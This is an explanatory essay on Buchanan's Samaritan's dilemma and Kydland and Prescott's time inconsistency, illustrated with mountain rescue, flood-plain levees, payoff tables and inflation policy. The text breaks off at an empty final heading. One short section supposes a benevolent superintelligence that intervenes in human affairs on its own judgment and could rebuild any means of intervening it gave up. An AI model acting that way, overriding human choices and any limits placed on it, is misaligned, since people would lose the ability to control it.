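# The Samaritan's Dilemma and the Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Rescue

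## Why a helper may want to promise not to help

The Samaritan's dilemma is a problem in economics and game theory about help that people can count on. A helper can give aid and wants to give it to anyone in need, and a recipient has some influence over whether they come to need it. Because help is sure to come, the recipient makes less effort or takes less care, and the helper ends up giving aid that a little foresight would have made unnecessary. The American economist James Buchanan named the problem in a 1975 essay, after the biblical parable in which a Samaritan cares for a stranger whom robbers have beaten and left on the road.

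In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem, now called time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best when someone makes it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though that person's aims have not changed. Plans to withhold help are an obvious candidate. A helper can easily decide in spring to make no more rescues, but will find it much harder to keep to that decision during a storm.

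### The climber and the rescue team

A climber is heading up a high, cold mountain. A rescue team with a helicopter is based at its foot and has always come when called. Because the climber knows this, he leaves his second stove and spare fuel in the car, and he keeps going towards the summit on an afternoon when he would otherwise have turned round. A storm traps him. He radios for help, and the team flies up in bad weather and rescues him.

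The team has had enough of this, so over the winter it posts a notice at the trailhead saying there will be no rescues on the upper mountain from next season. The climber reads the notice, decides that the people who wrote it would still come for him, and packs exactly as he did the year before. When the storm comes and he radios for help, somebody in the hut points out that a man is dying up there and the helicopter is standing outside, so the team goes to rescue him.

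Economists have applied this argument to Mount McKinley (Denali) in Alaska. In *Too Safe to Be Safe*, Clark and Lee (1997) argued on theoretical grounds that, as climbers adjusted over time, well-meant rescue efforts there could lead to more deaths than if nobody attempted rescue. Physicians had already suspected something similar. Wilson, Mills and colleagues reviewed the 1976 season, when ten of 587 climbers died on McKinley and neighbouring Mount Foraker, and listed "undue reliance on rescue by helicopter" among the causes, along with inexperience, poor leadership and faulty equipment. This was a clinical judgement, and they also found that the death rate was not significantly higher than in earlier years.

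The Straight Dope's column *Why should taxpayers pick up the tab* argues the other side, citing a fall of more than 90 percent in deaths per attempt on McKinley since the 1980s, with the rescue service in place throughout. This doesn't show that climbers became more careful, since better equipment and the rescues themselves would also lower the death rate. But it does make it hard to claim that rescue has made the mountain deadlier. The climber in the story illustrates a mechanism, but we need evidence to know how often real people behave like him.

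### The story as a game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of the players, the options open to each, the order in which they choose, and their payoffs. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for a player by that player's own standards, and it includes everything the player cares about. The climber's payoff depends on whether he reaches the summit, how heavy his pack is, and his chances of coming home.

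The team's payoff includes fuel, lost sleep and considerable danger to its own members. The CDC archive holds an official inquiry into the death of a 33-year-old volunteer mountaineering ranger in May 1998, whose body nobody recovered. The payoff also includes the climber's life, so the word covers more here than money or self-interest. The trouble in the story comes from the team's concern for the climber.

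For now, we need only rank the outcomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that a climber who takes every precaution, and so carries a heavy pack, never needs the rescue team. This is false, and that will matter a good deal later. The climber would most like to travel light with a team that will come, then to carry the heavy pack, and least of all to travel light with a team that stays home. The team would most like him to come down on his own, but if he is in trouble, it would rather fly out than leave him.

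A player's best response is the option that gives him the highest payoff given what the others do. The climber's best response is to travel light if the team will come and to carry the heavy pack if it won't. If he is stranded, the team's best response is to fly out and rescue him.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which nobody gains by changing only his own plan. The climber who travels light and the team that always comes are in a Nash equilibrium. So are a climber who packs the second stove and a team that plans never to fly. He packs it because he believes nobody will come, and the team loses nothing by its plan because he never calls. But the second equilibrium lasts only as long as he doesn't call, because if he did, the team would choose to fly.

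The two outcomes differ because of the order of events. The climber moves first, when he packs, and the team moves second, when it hears the radio. The way to solve a game like this is to reason backwards from the last move. Once the climber is stranded, the team prefers to fly, so it will. The climber can predict this when he packs, so he leaves the stove in the car. The notice the team puts up beforehand changes nothing, because it affects neither what the team can do when the call comes nor what it will want to do then.

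In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten turned this kind of reasoning into a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the players' plans to be best responses from every point in the game onwards, including points that nobody expects to reach. The team's plan never to fly fails at one such point, when the climber calls. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), one of the solutions in Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper is close to Selten's.

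A threat is credible if the people it concerns can see that whoever made it would carry it out, and empty if, at the moment of decision, that person would rather do something else. The logic is the same whether someone threatens to do harm or, as in the trailhead notice, only to stay in the hut. Sincerity does not help much. The team may have meant every word in January, but the climber only has to predict what they will want to do in July with a man on the radio.

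Now suppose that in spring the team sells the helicopter and the climber sees it go. This time the team has really moved first, because it cannot undo the sale when the call comes. The climber packs the second stove, and the team gets the outcome it likes best. Economists call this commitment, which means making it impossible, or not worthwhile, for oneself to depart later from an announced policy. The team gains by giving up an option because the climber sees what it is able to do and packs accordingly. If the team faced only the weather, an extra option could never hurt it, because it could leave the option unused. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, made the same point about governments, arguing that economic planners deal with people who reason about what the planners will do next.

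### Moral hazard

The climber's half of the story is called moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where the owner of an insured warehouse may not bother to replace a faulty sprinkler. The agricultural economist E. C. Pasour Jr., writing for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, called the Samaritan's dilemma a moral hazard problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma and the Welfare State* (1991). He added that there is no dilemma where need lies wholly beyond the victim's control. The Samaritan of the parable faced none, since the man on the road presumably could not have prevented the attack. Likewise, rescuing a climber hit by a rockfall that nobody could have foreseen does not encourage anyone to take less care.

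Pasour's essay is advocacy against the welfare state, and its larger claims about public aid need separate evidence. It also equates the Samaritan's dilemma with moral hazard a little too quickly. An insurer can manage moral hazard by contract. It can make the owner pay the first part of any loss or require a working sprinkler, and it is content to refuse claims that fall outside the terms. If the warehouse burns down and the loss is covered, the insurer would prefer not to pay, but the contract obliges it to. The rescue team has the opposite problem, because it would prefer to fly and nothing stops it. The Samaritan's dilemma therefore combines moral hazard on the recipient's side with a helper that cannot bring itself to refuse.

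### The puzzle

When the team took off, it correctly judged that there was a man on the mountain and that it could save him. Nor was it obviously weak. By the time the climber called, he had already packed without his stove, and nothing the team decided could change that. If no one else were ever going to climb, leaving him to die would have achieved nothing. The team used what economists call discretion, which means choosing whatever is best in the situation one faces at the time. Each of its choices was right when it made it, yet the result was worse than if it had had no helicopter.

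The result may not be worse for everyone. A standing offer of rescue cannot make an individual climber worse off by his own reckoning if he judges the dangers correctly and pays nothing for the flight, because he can still pack the second stove. The rescue team and whoever pays for the rescue are worse off. For everyone to lose, the climbers must bear some of the cost too.

Suppose there are several hundred identical climbers, whose permit fees fund the helicopter rescue team. Each travels light because his own caution would hardly change the fee. Since they all do this, the team flies every week, the fee goes up, and each climber pays more towards the flights than the lighter pack was worth to him. They would all be better off on a mountain with no helicopter, but each will keep travelling light as long as it is there. A climber's own misjudgement could do similar damage if he wrongly believed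 that the team could reach him in any weather.

The problem can arise even when all the climbers are alike. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, observed that complaints about government are easy to understand when the ruler is a greedy despot or when citizens want conflicting things. She found Kydland and Prescott's result more surprising because the trouble arises even in a society of identical households. The mountain with no helicopter looks good, however, only if careful climbers never need help. Otherwise some of them die there too, and the case for having the team promise not to rescue anyone depends on how many lives the promise would save and how many would be lost.

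### Buchanan, Kydland and Prescott

James Buchanan (1919–2013) spent his career on the economics of political decisions and, according to the profile *James McGill Buchanan Jr* (2025), won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his work on their contractual and constitutional foundations. In the 1975 essay he tried to explain why people go on helping those who make no effort in return, and why whole societies get stuck in that arrangement. A historical column in ProMarket stresses that the Samaritan suffers too, a point later economists tended to drop. She is unhappy when the recipient takes her money and does not work, and also unhappy if she refuses and has to watch him starve. Buchanan thought people had gone soft, and that the Samaritan lacks the "strategic courage" to accept pain now for the sake of better behaviour later.

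Kydland and Prescott shared the 2004 economics prize for this work and for their research on business cycles. In their 1977 paper, they set out to show that the mathematics engineers use to steer a changing system could also steer an economy whose citizens anticipate what the government will do next, but they concluded that it could not. The government in their argument knows the effects of its actions and has a fixed aim that everybody shares, yet it does worse by choosing the best action at each date than by following a rule, a policy fixed in advance. One of their everyday examples is flood protection for houses that nobody should have built, where levees take the place of the helicopter in the climber's story.

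The two accounts overlap on what happens at the trailhead, but they find different faults with the team. Buchanan would have urged it to be braver, at least when refusing a rescue this year might change how next year's climbers pack. For Kydland and Prescott, the team's character does not matter, because even a brave and far-sighted team would face the same temptation if it could choose freely at the last move. In their account, the team needs something to hold it to its plan. According to ProMarket, Buchanan also looked beyond courage to constitutional rules that everyone adopts in advance.

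### The same question about a superintelligence

Humanity could be in the climber's position, with a benevolent superintelligence in the team's. This would be a hypothetical AI that is far more capable than humans in nearly every field, cares about human welfare and has the power to intervene. If people expected it to step in before any disaster ran its course, they might take less care over wars, pathogens or their own institutions. Neither the 1975 essay nor the 1977 paper is about machines, so any conclusion about such a system is an inference from their arguments about charity and economic policy.

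A superintelligence might face a weaker version of this problem, or none. The rescue team regrets the climber's light pack because rescue flights are expensive and dangerous and sometimes arrive too late. A helper whose rescues were free, instant and complete would have less to regret, unless people becoming less careful were itself a harm. A superintelligence might also foresee the storm and prevent the emergency, or check every pack at the trailhead and help only those who had packed properly.

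If a superintelligence does face the problem, it may have trouble making a believable promise not to help. The team made its promise believable by selling its helicopter. If a superintelligence gave up some means of intervening, it might be able to build another within the hour, and people would know that.

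## Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma

Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay reprinted in *The Independent Review* in 2025, describes a helper with money to give and a recipient who could work for a living. Buchanan distinguished an active and a passive version of their situation. In both, the helper can end up supporting somebody who could have managed alone. But the promise that would solve the helper's problem differs between the two, and in the active version a promise never to help leaves the helper worse off than making no promise.

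### The active version

In the active version, the helper has already made clear that she wants to give, and the recipient decides whether to work. Buchanan ranked the four possible outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The table follows Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* and lists the helper's rank first.

| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
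|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper does not help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the recipient works, the helper gets 4 by helping and 2 by refusing. If he does not work, she gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing. Helping is better for her whatever he does, which makes it her dominant strategy. The recipient has no dominant strategy. With her help he would rather not work (4 against 3), and without it he would rather work than go hungry (2 against 1). Since he can see that she will help, he does not work. This outcome is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for him and the second-best for her.

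Going first would not by itself help the Samaritan. Sescon works through both orders of play. If she has to choose before he does, giving leads to a payoff of 3 for her and refusing leads to 2, so she gives. If he chooses first, she gives whatever he does. She lacks a way to make her help depend on his effort and to keep to that condition when he has made none.

### The passive version

The passive helper wants to help the recipient if he is not working, but would rather keep her money if he is supporting himself. The recipient takes the initiative, because he can get a gift from her by staying idle. Sescon likens her position to that of someone facing a ransom demand, because she would feel guilty about abandoning a person in dire need but sees no reason to give if she believes nothing worse will happen to him.

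The next table is inferred from those preferences and does not reproduce Buchanan's figures. It assumes that the recipient always welcomes help and that the helper most wants him to look after himself.

| | Recipient works | Recipient does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Helper helps** | 2, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Helper does not help** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game now has two equilibria. In one he works and she keeps her money, and in the other he stays idle and she pays. The least certain payoff is the helper's 2 for giving money to somebody who already works, but any rank below 4 would leave the two equilibria and the argument that follows unchanged.

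She prefers the equilibrium in which he works, and he prefers the one in which she pays. Sescon notes that the game has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, a standard model of conflict in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. Whoever visibly commits first gets the equilibrium they prefer. A climber who is already halfway up the mountain without his second stove has made such a commitment.

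Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, worked out a passive version in which the helper chooses how much money to give and the recipient chooses how hard to work. An extra pound matters less to the recipient the more he earns, so if he chooses first, the helper gives more the less he has earned. He foresees this and works less than she would like. If she fixes the sum first, his work can't affect it, so he works as much as suits him given that sum, which is also what she wants for him. In this model she can always reach her best outcome by moving first but never by moving last.

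Gary Becker's "rotten kid theorem" implies the opposite, that the altruist should act last. In it, a selfish child's actions affect the whole family's income, and a parent hands out money. The parent should wait, because the child will act for the family's good only if the parent can reward him afterwards. Dijkstra found that the better order depends on whose payoffs the selfish person's action affects. Going first gives the altruist her best outcome if, at the margin, the action affects only the selfish person's own payoff. Mountain rescue doesn't meet this condition, because a careless climber also endangers the helicopter crew. Even if a rescue team fixed in advance how much help it would give, climbers would still take too little account of the danger to the crew.

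### What the helper would have to promise

Suppose now that the helper can announce a policy before the recipient decides, and that the recipient believes her. Since each of them has two options, she has four possible policies. The table shows how he would respond to each and the resulting ranks, with hers listed first.

| Helper's policy | Active version | Passive version |
|---|---|---|
| Always help | He does not work: 3, 4 | He does not work: 3, 4 |
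| Never help (blanket refusal) | He works: 2, 2 | He works: 4, 2 |
| Help only if he works (conditional help) | He works: 4, 3 | He works: 2, 3 |
| Help only if he does not work | He does not work: 3, 4 | He does not work: 3, 4 |

In the active version, a blanket refusal to help gets the recipient to work, but it leaves both him and the helper worse off than when he takes advantage of her. Her payoff is 2 instead of 3. She wants to give money to a working man, which a blanket refusal rules out, so she does better by promising help only if he works, which gets her 4. In the passive version, she has no wish to help somebody who is already working, so a blanket refusal gives her everything she wants, and a promise to reward work would commit her to gifts she thinks unnecessary.

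The policies also differ in credibility. In either version, she would want to break the useful promise only if the recipient stayed idle, when keeping it would give her 1 instead of 3. In the active version, she would also want to break a blanket refusal if he worked, because turning him away would give her 2 instead of 4. He therefore has more reason to doubt the blanket refusal, which also serves her less well. Conditional help does, however, require her to find out whether he worked, which a blanket refusal does not.

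If a careful climber never needs rescue, the climber and the rescue team are in the passive version of the dilemma. The team does not want to fly up to a climber who is comfortable and has two stoves, so a notice ruling out all rescues would suit the team perfectly if the climber believed it.

On real mountains, rockfall can injure even careful climbers, so the team wants a helicopter standing by however the climbers pack. Standing by is then its dominant strategy, as helping is in the active version. The team's best outcome is careful climbers with a team on standby, and its worst is careless climbers without one. The order of the other two outcomes depends on the mountain. If careful climbers without a team die more often than careless climbers with one, the team's ranking matches Buchanan's active table, and refusing all rescues is worse than tolerating carelessness. If careful climbers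 without a team die much less often, refusing all rescues is better than tolerating carelessness, though still worse than rescuing only those who took care. Rescue from self-chosen danger therefore resembles the passive version when precautions work perfectly, and moves towards the active version as they become less reliable.

### Strategic courage

A helper with nothing to hold her to a policy can still act as though she were bound by one, refusing to help an idle recipient until he changes. This takes the strategic courage that Buchanan found lacking. According to ProMarket, Buchanan saw two routes to it. She can weigh the pain of refusing now against the benefit of the recipient working later. Or she can follow what Buchanan called an "ethic of personal responsibility" and help only people who are willing to make an effort, even when refusing hurts, because she thinks that is the responsible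 way to behave. Both routes make help conditional, so strategic courage suits the active version best.

Refusing help can only work where the refusal changes what somebody does later. FEE reports that Buchanan used the example of a teacher handing back exam papers. Raising the mark of one student who complains is easy at the time, but it brings more complaints after the next exam. Pasour gives the example of a parent in a shop who gives in to a child's pleading and can expect more of it on the next trip. In both cases the same people meet again and others hear what happened.

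Buchanan wrote, in a passage Sescon quotes, that "we may be simply too compassionate for our well-being", and he offered growing affluence as one explanation among many. He saw many social problems as symptoms of this one disease. *The Independent Review* reprinted the essay with a symposium and summed up the symposium's papers as showing a need for "a strong ethic of responsibility, strategic courage, and institutional restraints" (The Independent Review, 2025).

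Dughera and Marciano's *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (2025), one of the symposium's articles, discusses Buchanan's ethic of responsibility together with his proposal for institutions that avoid personal involvement. The ethic of responsibility requires the helper to have the courage to refuse help while watching somebody suffer, but she doesn't have to watch if an institution, or an agent acting on her behalf, makes the decision.

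The tables show what happens to a helper with certain preferences, but they do not establish the diagnosis, because they contain no information about how many people have those preferences or whether more people have them than a century ago. Buchanan's own treatment of law enforcement illustrates this. As ProMarket describes it, he applied the same framework to an owner whose property somebody keeps raiding. If enforcing her rights costs more than the thefts do, she puts up with the thefts, and the thief has nothing to fear. She feels no compassion for him and may even detest him, but she is in the same trap as the Samaritan because punishing him is expensive when the time comes to do so.

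The same trap appears in Buchanan's work on public goods, such as street lighting, which people can enjoy without paying. Someone who pays for a public good may want to exclude those who don't, but find that excluding them would cost more than it is worth. *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma* argues that the dilemma follows from his long-standing views on cooperation and free-riding, but that he did not take such situations seriously until the end of the 1960s. The essay's alarm about modern softness therefore looks like a product of its time, added to reasoning he could have set out calmly at any point in the previous decade.

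### Aid that replaces effort

In both tables, help makes the recipient less willing to work. Sescon argues that Buchanan's result holds only where aid is a substitute for the recipient's own effort. Where aid is a complement, making his effort more worthwhile, the dilemma disappears.

His example is a farming family that works four hours a day on a small plot and grows almost enough to eat. If food aid just covers the shortfall, they still work four hours. If it is more generous, they cut back to two. But if they own several more hectares that they cannot cultivate by hand, a small tractor and some training lead them to work eight hours and run a commercial farm. Without the extra land, the family works less after receiving the tractor, because they can rent it out and live partly on the rent.

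Sescon then lists twelve combinations of helper and recipient, according to how each responds to the other, and finds the dilemma in only two of them, Buchanan's active and passive versions. Some of the others end badly for the helper without being dilemmas. For instance, if a recipient would be idle with or without help, the help did not cause his idleness. Sescon also looked for the pattern in data on Philippine households. Gifts and money sent home were associated with shorter working hours overall, as would be expected if they substituted for work, but with longer hours among people who worked the most.

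Buchanan could accept nearly all of this. He wrote the preference for idleness into his tables (4 against 3 when help is on offer), so Sescon limits the argument more than he refutes it. Buchanan could also point to the rented-out tractor, since a helper who chooses aid for its good effects on effort has to know what the recipient will do with it. Sescon's distinction is still useful because a helper who can give the land and the tractor together never has to refuse anybody, and so needs no courage to escape the dilemma.

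Rescue is usually a substitute for care, so a climber who can count on a helicopter has less reason to carry a second stove. But if a rescue party can save only a climber who has a radio and enough shelter to last the night, the prospect of rescue gives him a reason to carry both. Rescue therefore encourages care that makes rescue possible, though it may discourage care that would have made it unnecessary.

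### How much altruism the dilemma needs

Dughera and Marciano (2022), in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, found that the helper's altruism alone does not explain the dilemma. To explain Buchanan's versions of it, they also had to include the displeasure a helper feels when she helps somebody who makes no effort in return.

In the active table, the recipient prefers help without work to help with work. A helper who cared only about her own expense and his happiness would share that preference, since the gift costs her the same either way. Buchanan's helper prefers help with work, so she must care about his effort for some other reason. Dijkstra made the same point about the active version in 2002, but thought plain altruism was enough to explain the passive one.

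In this invented example, the recipient's welfare is 12 with help and no work, 11 with help and work, 7 with work and no help, and 0 with neither. Help costs the helper 3. Her payoff is his welfare multiplied by the weight she gives it, minus the cost of any help. The last column subtracts a further 1.5 for her annoyance if she helps and he does not work.

| Outcome | Half weight | Full weight | Full weight, with annoyance |
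|---|---|---|---|
| Help, he works | 2.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Help, he does not work | 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| No help, he works | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| No help, he does not work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The helper who gives the recipient's welfare half weight has the passive preferences. She most wants him to work without her help, but she will pay if he doesn't work. The helper who gives it full weight and feels no annoyance has no dilemma, because she gets her highest payoff when he takes her money and stays at home, the outcome Buchanan complained about. If she does feel the annoyance, her payoffs become 8, 7.5, 7 and 0, which rank the outcomes in the same order as the active table.

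Buchanan would probably answer that he never said altruism caused the dilemma. Dughera and Marciano observe that he made no assumption about the Samaritan's motives. On ProMarket's reading, his Samaritan gives in order to change the recipient's behavior, and takes no pleasure in giving or in seeing the recipient better off. Buchanan's rankings would then already include the displeasure that Dughera and Marciano add. The word "compassionate" would describe only part of the Samaritan's concern, because a person has to mind idleness as well as suffering to face the active version of the dilemma.

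Dughera and Marciano also found that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. The invented numbers are consistent with this. Suppose one season of refusal would convince the recipient for good, and the helper counts future seasons as heavily as the present one. The passive helper gives up 3 this season and gains 0.5 in every later one, so she recovers her loss after six seasons. The annoyed helper in the last column gives up 7.5 for the same gain, so she needs fifteen. Kinder people therefore lose more by showing the courage Buchanan called for. A further result is that the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, which means roughly that a few people who behave differently will not displace it. This fits Buchanan's fear that whole societies can get stuck.

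In *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, Alain Marciano (2022) found that once altruism passes a certain threshold, the outcome Buchanan deplored is both the equilibrium and Pareto-efficient, meaning that no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. He concluded that both players are satisfied, so the situation is "not a dilemma at all".

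Pareto-efficiency is an easy test to pass here, because the recipient already has the outcome he likes best and any change would make him worse off. Even the equilibrium in Buchanan's active table passes, although the helper would prefer a different outcome. Dijkstra reached the opposite verdict for his model with sums of money and hours of work: when the helper cannot reach her best outcome by moving last, the result is not Pareto-efficient either. The recipient in that model works less than would suit him at the sum he receives, because looking poorer brings him more. If he worked a little longer for the same money, both he and a helper who cares about him would be better off. So efficiency depends partly on whether the recipient stays idle because he likes it, as in Marciano's case, or to look needy, as in Dijkstra's. The climber is mostly like Marciano's recipient, since he leaves the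 stove behind because it is heavy and not to attract a helicopter.

Buchanan would probably have kept his objection even where both players are content. Marciano's ProMarket column explains that enough pleasure in giving would remove the helper's dissatisfaction, but one person would still make the effort while the other did not, and Buchanan objected to this asymmetry. Marciano's own result also holds only while the players take the rules of the game and their own ethical rules as given. He notes that they could avoid the outcome by taking a constitutional perspective, which in Buchanan's work means asking what rules to adopt. The appeal to asymmetry saves the dilemma from Marciano's objection but changes the complaint. If the helper is happy to give and the recipient is happy to receive, Buchanan is making a moral judgement about people who could support themselves and don't, rather than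 pointing to a loss that either player would recognise. Critics have disputed that judgement on moral grounds.

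## Kydland and Prescott on why the best plan is abandoned

Buchanan's complaint rests partly on a judgement about idleness, but Kydland and Prescott's 1977 argument does not, because the government in it wants only what its citizens want. Kydland and Prescott had set out to apply optimal control theory, a mathematical method used by engineers, to an economy. In this method, a planner chooses the best action for the current situation, assuming that every later action will also be the best for its situation. This works for a rocket because its course today does not depend on what the engineers plan to do tomorrow, whereas what people do today often depends on what they think a government will do tomorrow.

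### The flood plain

Suppose society would do best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses are there, protecting them is worth the considerable expense. If everyone knew that the government would never build dams and levees, nobody would live there. But each person knows that if he and others build on the plain, the government will protect them. So people build houses there, and then the US Army Corps of Engineers builds the dams and levees.

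Kydland and Prescott added that people build on the flood plain in expectation of levees only if no law forbids it. With such a law in force, the government doesn't have to convince anyone that it would refuse to build levees. It can remain willing to help, since there are no houses to protect. But the law must be enforced before houses go up, when stopping a builder is easy. Once a family has moved in, the government would again be reluctant to carry out its plan.

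### Two periods

The general argument needs only two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies in periods one and two, and x₁ and x₂ for what private citizens decide in each. On the flood plain, x₁ is the number of houses people build and π₂ is the protection the government then provides. A social objective function, S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), measures how well things turn out, and everyone agrees on it. Private decisions depend on policy:

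x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The π₂ in the upper line causes the trouble. Citizens choose x₁ before the government carries out π₂, but their choice depends on the π₂ they expect, and their expectation is correct.

An optimal policy maximises S, given both equations. By the paper's definition, a policy is consistent if the government's choice in each period maximises S, taking as given the private decisions already made and assuming that it will choose later policies in the same way.

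Writers use "consistent" differently, and in the 1977 paper it does not mean that a policy is good. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, called it time-inconsistent to bail out people who had built on a flood plain. In the 1977 paper's terms, the promise to withhold a bailout is time-inconsistent and the bailout is the consistent policy, because a government deciding anew after the flood would choose it.

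At the best choice of π₂, a small change in it neither raises nor lowers S. For the consistent policy, this means

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

Here ∂S/∂π₂ is the rate at which S changes as π₂ increases and nothing else changes, and the other symbols work in the same way. The government weighs the direct effect of a little more protection and the effect on what citizens do in period two. For the optimal policy, the condition is

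∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The additional term is the effect of expected later policy on earlier private choices. Its first factor, ∂X₁/∂π₂, is the change in what citizens do in period one when they expect a little more protection later. The square bracket is the effect of that change on S, both directly and through period two. On the flood plain, the term covers the extra houses that people build because they expect levees, and the resulting harm. By period two the houses are standing and no levee decision can change their number, so a government doing its best from then on is right to leave the term out.

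An example with invented numbers illustrates what this can cost. Four families build on the plain regardless of what they expect, and one more builds for each house that families expect a levee to protect. A levee costs half the square of the number of houses it protects, and floods cost half the square of the number left exposed. The benefit of living on the plain is small enough to ignore.

| Policy | Houses | Protected | Exposed | Flood loss | Levee cost | Total cost |
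|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Optimal | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Once eight houses stand, the government's cheapest option is to build a levee that protects four of them. But four of the eight were built because people expected the levee, so four houses are exposed with or without it, and the money spent on it doesn't reduce that number.

The government would still abandon the optimal plan. With only four houses on the plain, it could protect two and cut the total cost from 8 to 4. If families expect that, six build, the government protects three, and the total cost is 9, which is already worse than having no levee. Families and the government keep adjusting to each other until there are eight houses and a levee that protects four.

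Kydland and Prescott found a similar pattern when they simulated a government that adjusts a tax credit for business investment. In each round, the government chose the best credit assuming that firms would keep investing as before. Firms then changed their behaviour, and the government chose again. In one simulation, the first two rounds made the economy steadier, but performance deteriorated after the third. The process settled on a policy that was worse than leaving the credit alone, by roughly as much as if the variables had been 10 percent off target on average. In another simulation, the process never settled, and each round brought bigger swings. Both economies were artificial, so the results are evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often.

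### One citizen or many

King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, developed the flood plain example into a full model and found that the houses may not be built. His citizens are all alike, and the government wants what they want. The numbers here are invented but satisfy his assumptions. A citizen's income is 100, but floods cut it to 60 if he lives on the plain and there is no dam. Living on the plain is worth an extra 5 to him, and a dam costs every citizen 20 in tax, wherever he lives. The table shows how well off he is in each case.

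| | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives elsewhere** | 100 | 80 |
| **Lives on the plain** | 65 | 85 |

If there is only one citizen, he stays away, so the government's inability to commit does no harm. He knows the government would build a dam for him, but he would have to pay for it, and 85 is less than 100.

With many citizens, no one person's choice affects whether there is a dam. Someone who expects the others to move to the plain also expects to pay for a dam, so he moves too and gets 85 instead of 80. If he expects them to stay away, he stays away and gets 100. Both outcomes are equilibria, and a society can get stuck in the worse one. King pointed out that citizens who voted before choosing where to live would unanimously ban building on the plain, but once settled there, they would unanimously vote for the dam. He connected this with the literature on the Samaritan's dilemma, in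 which limits on individual choice may be justified when policymakers cannot commit.

In King's flood plain example, the government does not protect a single house, but a rescue team will fly out for a single climber, and every permit holder shares the cost. A climber can therefore gain by packing light even if all the others are careful, so mountain rescue lacks the good equilibrium in King's example, where everyone is careful.

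### Patents and inflation

Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, everyone except the inventor would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government choosing afresh would refuse to protect it. Inventors would foresee this and invent less. Kydland and Prescott noted that few people would seriously propose withdrawing protection in this way. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement it gives inventors against the cost to consumers of a temporary monopoly. They already compare rules when they think about patents, and in 1977 Kydland and Prescott urged them to do the same for the economy as a whole.

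Inflation was the paper's main case. Kydland and Prescott assumed that unemployment falls below its normal rate only when prices rise faster than people expect. If people expected stable prices, a little inflation would reduce unemployment, and the government would be tempted to create some. People know this, so they expect inflation, and the expected rate settles where a further surprise would do more harm than good. The country ends up with inflation and no reduction in unemployment. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, showed that a standard version of this argument depends on the government wanting more output than the economy normally produces, perhaps because taxes discourage work. He also found a mixed historical record, in which governments sometimes resisted the temptation. Britain after the Napoleonic Wars and the United States after the Civil War pushed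 prices down to return to their old gold parities, and in his own day Germany, Japan and Switzerland kept inflation low even though their central banks had discretion.

### What time inconsistency is not

Kydland and Prescott said explicitly that short-sightedness is not why the government abandons the best plan. The government in their model considers the effect of its decision on the entire future, but it has no way to make future policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affect what people do now. In the levee example, a government with unlimited patience would still protect four of the eight houses.

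The government in Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper abandons the best plan even though it knows how strongly and how soon its measures will take effect. Milton Friedman had argued in 1948 for fixed rules partly because policymakers lack this knowledge. More foresight among citizens can even make matters worse, because the extra families build only if they foresee the levee.

A government that abandons its plan is choosing what has become the better option, so it isn't weak-willed either. A weak-willed person knows what would be best and does something else. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the case against discretion is not that policymakers "are stupid or evil". Willpower could still help, as Buchanan hoped, but the government would need it to carry out a plan that was by then the worse option.

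Time inconsistency also differs from a change in tastes, as when someone plans to save next year but by then cares more about spending. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, credited the economist Robert Strotz with analysing such cases in the 1950s. Strotz showed that a person whose tastes stay the same will keep to a plan that was best at the start. Chari wrote that the modern problem arises without any change in tastes because there is more than one decision maker. Fischer counted a plan as inconsistent only if the planner would drop it even though no new information had appeared. By that definition, a rescue team that promised to stay home is abandoning its plan if it flies in exactly the storm it had in mind, but it may simply be learning if it flies because the storm is worse than anyone forecast.

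### Rules with conditions

Before 1977, as Fischer explained, the case for rules had a logical weakness. A policymaker with discretion could follow any good rule and still change course when necessary, so discretion seemed at least as good as any rule. Kydland and Prescott answered that people respond to the discretion itself. Families build on the flood plain if the government is free to protect them, even if it says it won't.

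The government has to settle its response in advance, but that response can vary with circumstances. Buol and Vaughan contrasted a rule of "no flood relief, period" with one that pays each victim up to 10 percent of the damaged property's pre-flood value. The limited payment still encourages some building on the flood plain, but much less than full compensation would, and it does not leave victims destitute for the sake of a principle.

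The rules that did better in the 1977 simulations also varied with circumstances, since the tax credit responded to the state of the economy. But Kydland and Prescott preferred rules that the public could easily understand, so that any departure would be obvious. They also suggested that Congress could pass such rules with a two-year delay before they took effect, which would make it almost impossible to respond quickly to events by changing the rules.

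### When the problem disappears

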